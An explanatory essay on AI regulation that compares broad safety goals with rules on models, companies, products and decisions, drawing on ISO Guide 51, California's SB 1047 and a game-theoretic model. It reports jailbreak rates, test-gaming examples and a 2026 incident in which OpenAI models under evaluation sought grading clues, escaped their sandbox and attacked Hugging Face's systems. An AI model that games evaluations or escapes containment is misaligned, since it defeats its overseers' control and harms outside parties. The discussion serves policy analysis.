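# Regulating "safe AI" in general, or protecting people product by product and decision by decision

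## What "safe AI" means and how law can use it

A legislature can require artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe in general, whatever its use. Or it can write separate rules for particular products that contain AI, such as vehicles, medical devices and toys, and for particular decisions that organisations use AI to help make about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It can also do both. The choice became harder after 2022, when companies began to sell general-purpose models on a large scale. These models can do many tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The developer builds the model, and a deployer uses it in a product, a service or a decision, often knowing little about how the developer made it.

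Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a wide range of uses. Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing arm, lists internet companies, commercial banks, carmakers and phone brands among the Chinese businesses that use its models. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes a driving system built on Qwen2.5-VL, a version of Qwen that handles images as well as text. The system uses the view ahead of the car, a target point and the car's own state to describe the scene in writing and plan a path and speed for the next few moments. HuatuoGPT-Vision, one of the medical models covered in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), is a larger model from the same series that was trained further on medical data. Toy makers and employers use general-purpose models too. One model could therefore realistically steer a car, read a scan, talk inside a toy and rank job applicants,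 and it would need different qualities to count as safe in each job.

In a car, a safe model is one that seldom causes a crash. A crash can physically injure people within seconds, including pedestrians who never chose to use the product.

With the scan, the danger is a wrong reading that a doctor acts on, and how often that happens depends heavily on the task. Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, tested five models on seven radiology tasks at the Mayo Clinic without training them for those tasks. They found high accuracy on some important tasks. But when judging how badly a patient's movement had spoiled an MRI scan, three of the five models labelled at least 99% of the scans "none or minimal", which makes them useless for that purpose. MedGemma, a model with medical training, was the best at ranking the same scans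 by severity, scoring 0.821 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it labelled 93% of them "severe". On a task about types of MRI sequence, it scored 0.495, no better than chance. Even "safe for radiology" is too broad a description of such a model, because its performance varies so much between radiology tasks.

Accuracy does not make an AI toy safe, because a correct answer about knives that is harmless to an adult who is cooking is dangerous to a four-year-old. The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025) reports that a consumer group warned about Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended the toy's developer in response, for breaking its usage policies.

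AI that ranks job applicants can discriminate without physically injuring anyone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen language models as résumé screeners, using more than 24,000 matched pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the group from 2023, called back White applicants more often than Black applicants by 2.12 percentage points, and men more often than women by 1.92 points. Among the newer models, the gender gap had disappeared or reversed in favour of women, and in some the racial gap had reversed too. The auditors count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Unlike the victim of a crash, a rejected applicant cannot tell that something went wrong, because a two-point gap shows up only across thousands of comparisons.

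### The engineering definition and its gaps

Engineers settled on a definition of safety long before general-purpose models existed. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) published it in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. Guide 51, as it is usually called, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

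None of this requires zero risk, and the two bodies consider it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards, as people commonly do. They advise drafters to avoid the word wherever possible and state the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". The same advice would replace "safe AI" with something like "a car that stops for pedestrians" or "a toy that will not tell a child where to find matches".

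The definition leaves open who might be harmed, how likely the harm is, and who decides what is tolerable. A lawmaker who uses the word in a law has to settle these questions.

The Guide's list of harms covers health, property and the environment. A biased screener that rejects someone damages none of these, so it is safe under the engineering definition. Writers on AI have broadened the list. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions", and includes threats to human existence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further, arguing that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI systems. They oppose reserving the term for catastrophes from future systems or treating the subject as a branch of safety engineering,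 because they want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. This breadth seems reasonable for a research field, which loses little by including too much. But a statute that banned "unsafe" AI in this sense would put a car crash, an unfair loan refusal and a chatbot's bad advice under one prohibition, and companies would have to guess which of them a regulator had in mind.

The Guide breaks likelihood into three factors: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose a talking toy gives a dangerous instruction in one conversation out of 10,000. A child who has five conversations a day will hear one about every five and a half years. Across 100,000 such toys, children will hear fifty a day. Whether any of the fifty ends in an injury depends on the child's age and on whether a parent is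 in the room. Since all of these figures describe the same toy, a law that uses the word "unlikely" has to specify whether it means per conversation, per child or per year of sales.

Under the Guide, society decides what level of risk is tolerable, based on current values, what is technically achievable, what the product has to do, and cost. The Guide adds that this level needs review when technology makes further improvement affordable. The tolerable level also varies by product. The electrotechnical vocabulary Electropedia's *safety* (2023), in an entry on energy storage systems, includes a note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, calls for separate thresholds in each sector on the ground that systems are rarely safe in the abstract.

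Society has mostly not decided how much risk it will tolerate from the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that developers' frameworks for these models therefore offer security rather than safety. In computing, security means enforcing a policy, written by a system's owner, that divides the system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. Developers of frontier models likewise write and enforce their own risk thresholds, which gives no evidence that the public accepts the remaining risk. The paper also points to the United Kingdom, which in 2025 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards national security and crime. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar complaint about military uses, where the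 lack of any agreed tolerance for AI risk has let technologists substitute their own definition of safety for established defence standards. The criticism applies well to documents that companies write for themselves, but less well to statutes, because a legislature that sets a threshold is one of the ways in which a society decides what it will tolerate. How far a statute avoids the criticism therefore depends largely on whether the legislature sets the threshold itself or tells companies to do it.

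### Downstream and upstream safety

The engineering definition assumes that someone can look at a system in its setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They describe a method that starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and works back through the failures that could cause it, down to a sticking valve. Engineers then add controls until the risk is acceptable. The controls depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its contact force. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are the maintenance staff, who above all need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

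Upstream safety concerns the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Developers ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control. They test for these risks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and with red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. McDermid and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's framework, which set thresholds in four areas: a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, its usefulness for biological threats, its usefulness for cyberattacks, and its ability to speed up AI development. Downstream engineers would not yet call these hazards, because a model that can run copies of itself might use them to cause damage, to search for signs of cancer, or for something trivial such as drawing pictures.

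Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. Upstream evaluations report that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards, succeed at rates in the tens of percent, at least a hundred thousand times higher. McDermid and colleagues nonetheless decline to call the jailbreak rate unacceptable, because that depends on how the model is used. The Guide's breakdown of probability shows why. A jailbreak rate is the chance of success once somebody tries. It doesn't measure how many people will try, or what stands between the model's output and an injury. The rate may hardly matter for a model that plans a ship's voyage and takes no text from strangers, but it matters a great deal for one that anyone can question about pathogens.

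A developer could try to analyse a model once for all uses, sparing every deployer the work. Car makers have tried this with components. The automotive standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to assess a part "out of context", meaning separately from any particular vehicle. One of the York engineers advised on such an assessment of a flat electric motor. The analysis had to allow for every arrangement a manufacturer might choose, such as one motor on each wheel, one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or rear-wheel drive only. This turned out to be harder than analysing an actual car, and a general-purpose model has vastly more possible arrangements than a motor.

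Still, downstream work on each product cannot replace upstream work on the model. If a hundred products run on one model, a flaw in it can make them all fail in the same way at the same time. An engineer who studies each product alone will miss this. Some people also use models directly, without a product in between. The York engineers would therefore leave ships to the maritime regulator and cars to the vehicle regulator, and have a national AI regulator handle direct uses and dangers that cut across sectors. People still dispute whether a model can be safe or unsafe in itself, and the answer affects what a rule should apply to.

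### One word, two American texts

Lawmakers can be far apart even when they all invoke safety, as two American documents from 2022–2024 show. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024), an essay in the magazine Tech Policy Press, compares the two.

The earlier document, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), lists five protections but had no binding force, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2022) noted. The first protection is against "unsafe or ineffective systems". The detailed text on it, *Safe and Effective Systems*, leans towards protecting people product by product. It calls for tests before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones, and for new tests when a deployment differs materially from the last. The system has to at least match existing human performance, and the tests may lead to a decision not to deploy it.

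The other is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which passed both houses in late August 2024. It mainly targeted models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The bill required the developer of such a model to take reasonable care against "critical harm", and prohibited releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The developer also had to write its own safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.

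Wang claims that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. A model could plainly satisfy the bill and fail the Blueprint. A small résumé screener falls far below the bill's thresholds however badly it discriminates, and a very large model that passed every test for critical harm could still sort applicants by race. It is less clear that a model could satisfy the Blueprint and fail the bill. Wang reads the Blueprint as concerned with ordinary operating conditions and the bill as concerned with malicious actors. But in the Blueprint the White House also tells developers to look for "risks resulting from purposeful misuse" and to mitigate unsafe outcomes beyond the intended use, so a developer who followed it conscientiously would have to give some thought to weapons. The Blueprint does lack any threshold for such dangers, and any method for examining a model that has no intended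 use yet. Wang also places discrimination under the Blueprint's safety principle, whereas the White House listed protection from algorithmic discrimination separately. The two principles overlap, since the safety text calls for error rates by demographic group, but the White House evidently doubted that the word "safe" would cover unfair treatment on its own.

Wang explains how one word can serve such different purposes by calling AI safety a boundary object, a loosely shared idea that lets communities work together while each keeps its own precise meaning. His example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which treated civil rights, job losses, biological security and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models all as matters of safety. The drawback he sees is that a universal word can hide whose safety is at stake. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala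 Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs does not face something existential "for her". Wang's account is a good explanation of why "safe AI" attracts wide support in a legislature. It also suggests trouble later, because a judge deciding a single case has to pick one meaning, which the supporters never had to do.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the Californian bill on 29 September 2024, largely for reasons concerning how and where AI is used. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions, and that it put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He thought that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed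 with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. In 2025 California took up a narrower bill, SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Three forms a law can take

A *broad safety goal* is a legal aim that AI be safe, stated without naming a product, a use or a measured limit. The Blueprint's promise of protection from unsafe systems fits this definition fully, though it is not binding. SB 1047 comes close. It named certain harms and put figures on some of them, but the duty it set was "reasonable care", which cannot be measured.

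A *product-specific rule* ties a requirement to one kind of product. The Guide's model of a good requirement is one such rule. It requires a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h to stop within a stated number of metres, which an inspector can check in an afternoon.

A *decision-specific rule* imposes a requirement or grants a right for one kind of decision about a person. A legislature might forbid hiring software from treating equally qualified applicants differently by race, or give borrowers the right to know why they were refused a loan. Nobody has to prove an injury, so this kind of rule covers a résumé screener that counts as safe under the engineering definition.

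Much of the practical difference is in who assesses the risks. ISO/IEC tells drafters that the critical issue is whether the committee assesses known hazards itself and writes the result into the standard, or leaves each manufacturer to find and assess its own. A stopping distance comes from the first method, and a duty of reasonable care belongs to the second. Such a duty can cover a danger that no committee foresaw, but everyone is unsure what counts as compliance until a regulator or a court decides.

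Standards bodies combine both approaches. Their basic safety standards set principles for a wide range of products, group standards cover families of products, and each product standard covers its own subject and refers to the broader standards for the rest. A theoretical argument supports layers in AI law as well. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a market in which the creator of a general-purpose model sets its initial safety and performance, a specialist adapts it for one field, and the two share the revenue on terms agreed beforehand. In the model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialist can backfire. Suitable standards for both firms can leave both better off and raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels, because each firm can count on the other's effort. The result is mathematical and assumes idealised firms, with no field data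 to support it, but it gives a reason to doubt that regulating uses alone will always be the cautious option.

The Guide has drafters settle whom a safety standard addresses, whom it affects, what type it is, and whether it will be used for testing or for conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the requirements, before they start writing. Drafting an AI law takes much the same work. The drafter has to decide which harms "safe" refers to, and then whether the rule applies to, for example, a model, a company, a product or a use. The drafter also has to choose how precise the rule should be, anywhere from "reasonable care" to a number of metres. The EU AI Act starts with broad requirements and relies on technical standards to make them checkable. The rule also needs a test for compliance and an authority able to act when someone has not complied. Vehicles, medical devices,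 toys and decisions about people already have their own regulators and courts, but a model that helps a stranger make a weapon belongs to none of those fields.

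## Choosing what the rule applies to

A hospital that buys software to summarise its doctors' notes relies on at least two companies. A large developer builds a general-purpose model, and a medical software firm adapts it for clinics. The computer scientist Benjamin Laufer uses this example in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* to show how the two companies divide the safety work. The developer decides how to train and test the model and what safeguards to build in. The software firm decides how to validate the summaries in clinical work, when a person should review them and how to track errors. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software firm cannot easily find flaws that came with the model.

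A legislature that wants to prevent dangerous errors in the summaries has four possible targets. It could regulate the model, for instance by making the developer test any model above a certain size before release. It could regulate the company, and give large developers duties whatever models they build. It could regulate the product, and make the software firm prove its summaries accurate before selling them. Or it could regulate the use, and require a doctor to check each summary before relying on it. A law with a broad safety goal could use any of these targets. California's SB 1047, for example, attached its duty of reasonable care to large models.

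### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They give the example of phishing emails, which try to trick readers into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model drafting the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put most defences where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses have done for about two decades.

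Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Disinformation does not require false statements. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that accurately summarises a news story cannot predict whether someone will add misleading context later.

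The argument is stronger for email than for pathogens. A mail filter that misses one message in a hundred is still useful, but a defence that fails against one pathogen in a hundred could lead to a great many deaths. For pathogens, it may therefore be worth adding a safeguard in the model even if it then refuses some legitimate biology requests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, written in March 2024, also relied partly on the laboratory work being the hard part. That point gets weaker as models get better at guiding people through it.

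They accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so they want developers to train models to refuse such requests. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify consent. Even so, they think developers are right to block all nude images, a restriction they find much easier to justify than blocking all emails. Cullen O'Keefe takes a similar view in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. On both accounts, a safeguard in the model makes sense when it prevents a lot of harm with little burden on legitimate users, and someone has to judge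 that separately for each danger.

Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, compares AI to a laptop. People do good and bad things with laptops, but he doesn't consider a laptop safe or unsafe in itself, and he would rather talk about unsafe applications of AI than about unsafe AI. He contrasts the laptop with an unsafe aeroplane, which is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot because the danger lies in its construction. The case for regulating the model therefore depends on whether it can go badly wrong even when people use it carefully. The laptop comparison is fair for a model that only produces text when asked, but weaker for an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

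Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a more legal version of the argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Before general-purpose models, regulators dealt with systems such as software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or vetting tenants. Such software all helps someone decide about a person, and its dangers are similar, mainly unfairness and a lack of transparency, so one law can sensibly cover all three uses. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have no such common purpose, so the dangers change with each job. A rule that covers the model in every role has to leave out the details that make each role risky. Lawmakers then have to rely on technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but poor guides to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues call the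 resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They also doubt that tests of a model on its own can predict the harm it will do in use.

Companies can also design around technical thresholds. The European Union's law on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercially useful traits. Wang and colleagues point out that these crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. A threshold based on computing power could similarly miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing and cover a large climate model that harms nobody.

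They would still allow technical thresholds as a last resort, if regulating uses is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the threshold's benefits outweigh its harms. They have catastrophic risks particularly in mind, since a remedy after an irreversible disaster comes too late. They also would not exempt the developers of general-purpose models from responsibility for what happens downstream, because these few companies have great market power and keep control of the core components.

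### Harm before anything goes on sale

Under product regulation, a firm usually develops a product, someone evaluates it, and it then either goes on sale or goes back for more work. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) gives two reasons why this order fails for advanced AI.

A finished system's behaviour in tests is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in use. Korzekwa recalls a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned from human feedback to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another case, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop the digital organisms in his evolution simulation from replicating faster. After every mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication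 rates rose anyway, because organisms evolved that recognised the test environment's inputs and stopped replicating there. These organisms were far too simple to intend anything, so a system can pass a test and misbehave afterwards without any wish to deceive, as long as the selection process rewards passing.

His other reason is that AI can do serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it. In 2023 this was mostly a forecast, but it happened in the summer of 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested models on cybersecurity challenges. The models looked online for answers and for clues about how the company was grading them, instead of solving the challenges. They broke out of the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for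 sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released these models to the public, so a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

In Ng's terms, the incident resembles both the laptop and the aeroplane. OpenAI's staff were hardly careful, since they gave the models plenty of time and computing power, did not monitor them and relied on inadequate controls. But nobody told the models to attack anyone, and MacCarthy and Beier expect that a sufficiently powerful model could escape even the best sandbox available. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research. These would govern how a company runs its experiments, rather than the model's properties or how customers use it.

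Korzekwa still thinks product rules could be part of a wider approach, especially early on, and he declines to propose a replacement. His objection is also weak against rules for ordinary products. A faulty brake line cannot hurt the public before the car is on the road, and a talking toy or a program that reads scans cannot hurt the public before people use it.

Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that product rules cannot weigh benefits in one field against harms in another. A model's general knowledge and skill at explaining make it a good tutor for children but also make it useful to criminals, and a developer can hardly separate the two uses. Fraud regulators will look at scams, biosecurity experts at pathogens and unions at jobs, and each group will ask for restrictions without counting the benefits elsewhere. Product regulation takes more account of benefits than this suggests.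 Under ISO/IEC's Guide 51, the tolerable level of risk depends partly on what the product has to do and what safety costs. But regulators make this judgement for one product at a time, so a medical regulator has no reason to consider how well a model teaches.

Leicht also points to harms that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from many devices and apps spreading together, and a regulator who checked each one before release would have missed it. Autonomous agents create another difficulty, because an agent that works for many people on vague instructions is not clearly carrying out the wishes of any one of them. He therefore wants governments to regulate the inputs to AI, such as companies, computing power and data, and to control its outputs less. He admits that this means accepting some scams, some job losses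 and some easier crimes. He thinks these harms are worth accepting because political support for AI rules is limited and product rules would use it up, but he gives little evidence for this political claim.

### Regulating the company

People who want rules on uses and people who want rules on companies agree that the model is usually the wrong target. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also doubt that safety is a property of models, but they conclude that the law should focus on the large companies at the frontier.

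Their case against model thresholds begins with OpenAI's release of o1, just after the veto of SB 1047. The bill's computing threshold was based on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable, but o1 gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using more computing power when answering each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

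It is also hard to say what counts as training. Developers use models to generate artificial training data, and a legislator would have to decide whether to count the computing power this uses. The legislator would also have to decide whether to count work that is repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, its training total might never stop growing. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for the behaviour.

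They find rules on uses no less burdensome. Texas legislators seriously considered House Bill 1709 until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments whenever a system made decisions that materially affected someone's access to services or jobs. Its broad definition of "decision" included small choices on the way to the final one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good argument against that definition but a weaker one against decision-specific rules in general, since a law could cover only systems that rank or reject applicants, which would exclude the advertisement.

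Their stronger objection is that users cannot deal with some dangers. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, a hospital or bank that uses it can seldom detect this and may be among the victims.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the law to any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they leave open what such a company would have to do. The duties could cover dangers that arise outside any one model. For example, a company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are each fairly harmless alone, such as a capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

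They compare banks with drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one by one because developing a drug takes a long time and a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise many financial institutions as whole organizations because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. A developer that runs a model for hundreds of millions of people resembles a bank because it has to keep watching for new attacks and can change the model at any time.

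The comparison fits a company that keeps its model on its own computers. It fits less well when a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, as the Chinese firm Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Other people can then run and modify the model, and supervising Moonshot will not control what they do. Spending, like computing power, is a proxy. It changes more slowly and is easier for a legislator to follow, but a company that builds something dangerous for $900 million would fall below the suggested threshold.

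Few of these writers want rules to apply to only one target. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, from their proposal and accept that some rules on uses may be justified. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in every industry that applies AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that the developers of those models cannot be expected to do it alone. If the law gives duties to several firms in the chain, though, each will take account of the others' duties.

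### How a rule on one firm changes the other

Product liability law already deals with chains of suppliers. Under American law, a company that supplies a part for a larger product is generally liable only if the part is defective, if fitting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it. Courts can apply this rule to a brake or a battery, which remains a separate object inside the car. Wang and colleagues note that a firm that adapts a general-purpose model changes the part itself, so a court would have to work out who altered what before deciding who caused the harm.

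Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study what happens earlier, when the firms decide how much to spend on safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* they set out a game with two players, a developer and a deployer, which moves in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer, both or neither.
2. The developer builds a model and brings its safety to a level called β₀.
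3. The deployer adapts the model and brings the finished product to a level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two firms share. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

The full game also includes investment in performance, but a version with safety alone is enough to show the mechanism. In the 2025 version of the paper, the payoffs are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
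- Deployer: (1−δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁−β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The cost coefficients c₀ and c₁ multiply squared amounts, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds, but both earn revenue from the final level of safety.

Take r = 2, an equal split (δ = 0.5) and costs c₀ = c₁ = 1. The developer's payoff is then β₁ − β₀², and the deployer's is β₁ − (β₁−β₀)². Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the deployer's. Without regulation, the deployer does best by adding 0.5 to the developer's safety level, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than it earns. The developer knows this, so it expects a payoff of β₀ + 0.5 − β₀², which is highest when β₀ is 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

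Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.8 for the deployer alone, below the 1.0 the firms already reach. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer can no longer stop at 0.5 and has to bring the product up to 0.8 by itself. This costs the deployer 0.64 and leaves it with 0.16, which is still better than walking away with nothing. The developer earns 0.80 without spending anything, compared with 0.75 if it invests as before. It therefore invests nothing, and the product's safety level falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

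Other floors give very different results with the same numbers:

| Rule | Developer's investment (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.8 for the deployer | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Floor of 0.8 for the developer | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| Floor of 2 for the deployer | 0.59 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0.00 |
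| Floors of 1 for the developer and 2 for the deployer | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, a floor for the deployer alone backfires only between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75 the developer earns more by continuing to invest, and above 1.0 the law forces safety past the level the firms would have chosen. A strict floor has another drawback. At 2, the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer from leaving and takes all the profit.

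With floors for both firms, safety doubles and each earns more than it did without regulation. The firms could not have reached this result just by promising to invest more. Once the developer had brought the model to 1, the deployer would earn 1.25 by stopping at 1.5, but only 1.00 by going on to 2 as promised. If the deployer stopped there, the developer would earn only 0.50. The developer can foresee this, so it would invest less from the start. The floors make the promise binding, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

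The example splits the revenue equally, but the paper also lets the firms bargain over the split once they know the rule. With a floor of 0.8, bargaining would solve the problem. If the firms gave the developer just under 40% of the revenue, it would earn more by investing than by leaving the work to the deployer, and safety would stay at 1.0. The developer would earn about 0.64, down from 0.80 under an equal split in which the deployer did all the work, but the deployer's gain would raise their combined payoff from 0.96 to about 1.48. Bargaining does not always help, though. The 2025 paper includes a similar game in which safety is 0.50 without regulation and the floor is 0.49. Even when the firms choose the share that gives them the most in total, safety drops to 0.49, a loss of only 2%.

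The theorems in the 2026 version show that when costs take the squared form and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, there is always some floor for the deployer alone that backfires. In simulations where the firms could bargain, only a narrow range of floors backfired and the loss of safety was modest, while a wider range left both firms better off.

The model also rests on strong assumptions. It treats safety as a single number, so a unit of safety from the developer is as good as one from the deployer. This is doubtful in the hospital example, because the software firm can't easily repair a hidden flaw in the AI model and the developer can't check summaries against a clinic's records. The main results concern one developer and one deployer. The paper acknowledges that competition between developers could reduce the backfiring, since deployers would prefer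 an AI model whose developer had already invested in safety. Its real-world parallel is Amazon, which has pressured its delivery contractors and denied liability for fatal crashes involving them.

The assumption that matters most for choosing a target is that buyers pay for safety. If they did not, firms would not invest in it without regulation, and no floor could make things worse. A hospital probably does pay more for software that makes fewer errors. An employer has less reason to pay for a résumé screener that treats applicants fairly, because the harm falls on rejected applicants, who are not the customers. The risk of backfiring is therefore a weaker objection to rules on automated decisions than to rules on products whose buyers are the people at risk.

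For those products, the danger comes from setting the floor at or slightly below what firms already achieve. Regulators have good reasons to do this, since a standard based on existing practice is easy to justify and few companies will fight it. To avoid the danger, a regulator would need to either know how safe the products already are and set the floor clearly above that level, or give the developer a duty of its own.

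## Deciding how precise the rule should be

People who call an AI law "broad" may mean that it covers many systems, or that it doesn't specify what anyone has to do. These are separate choices, and a drafter can combine them in any way, as four invented rules show:

| | Vague demand | Precise demand |
|---|---|---|
| Covers many AI systems | AI systems must be reasonably safe | An AI system that talks to people must begin by telling them it is an AI |
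| Covers one product | Talking toys must be suitable for young children | Talking toys must stop recording within two seconds of the last word |

A broad safety goal is vague by definition, but a product-specific rule can be vague too. California's SB 1047 specified fairly precisely which models it covered, but its requirement of "reasonable care" was vague. A narrower definition of "decision" would have fixed the problem with the Texas bill, which was its coverage, but a similar change to SB 1047 would not have clarified how much care was reasonable.

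### When precision is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the economics of choosing between precise and vague laws. He defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. With a standard, a judge or an official decides the content afterwards, for example by judging whether a driver's speed was reasonable. (Standards in this sense are different from the technical standards that bodies such as ISO publish.) Kaplow treats the timing of a law's content separately from its level of detail. A speed limit is a rule whether it sets one number for every road or a long schedule for different vehicles and weather.

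Rules usually take more effort to create than standards, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. But standards take more effort to use, because everyone who must obey one has to work out what it means for them, and a court has to do so again if there is a dispute.

Suppose a precise rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a vague standard costs 20 to write and 5 per application. For *n* applications, the totals are:

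- Rule: 100 + *n*
- Standard: 20 + 5*n*

The standard and the rule both cost 120 when *n* is 20, and the rule is cheaper when *n* is larger. With five applications, the standard costs 45 and the rule 105. With 1,000, the standard costs 5,020 and the rule 1,100.

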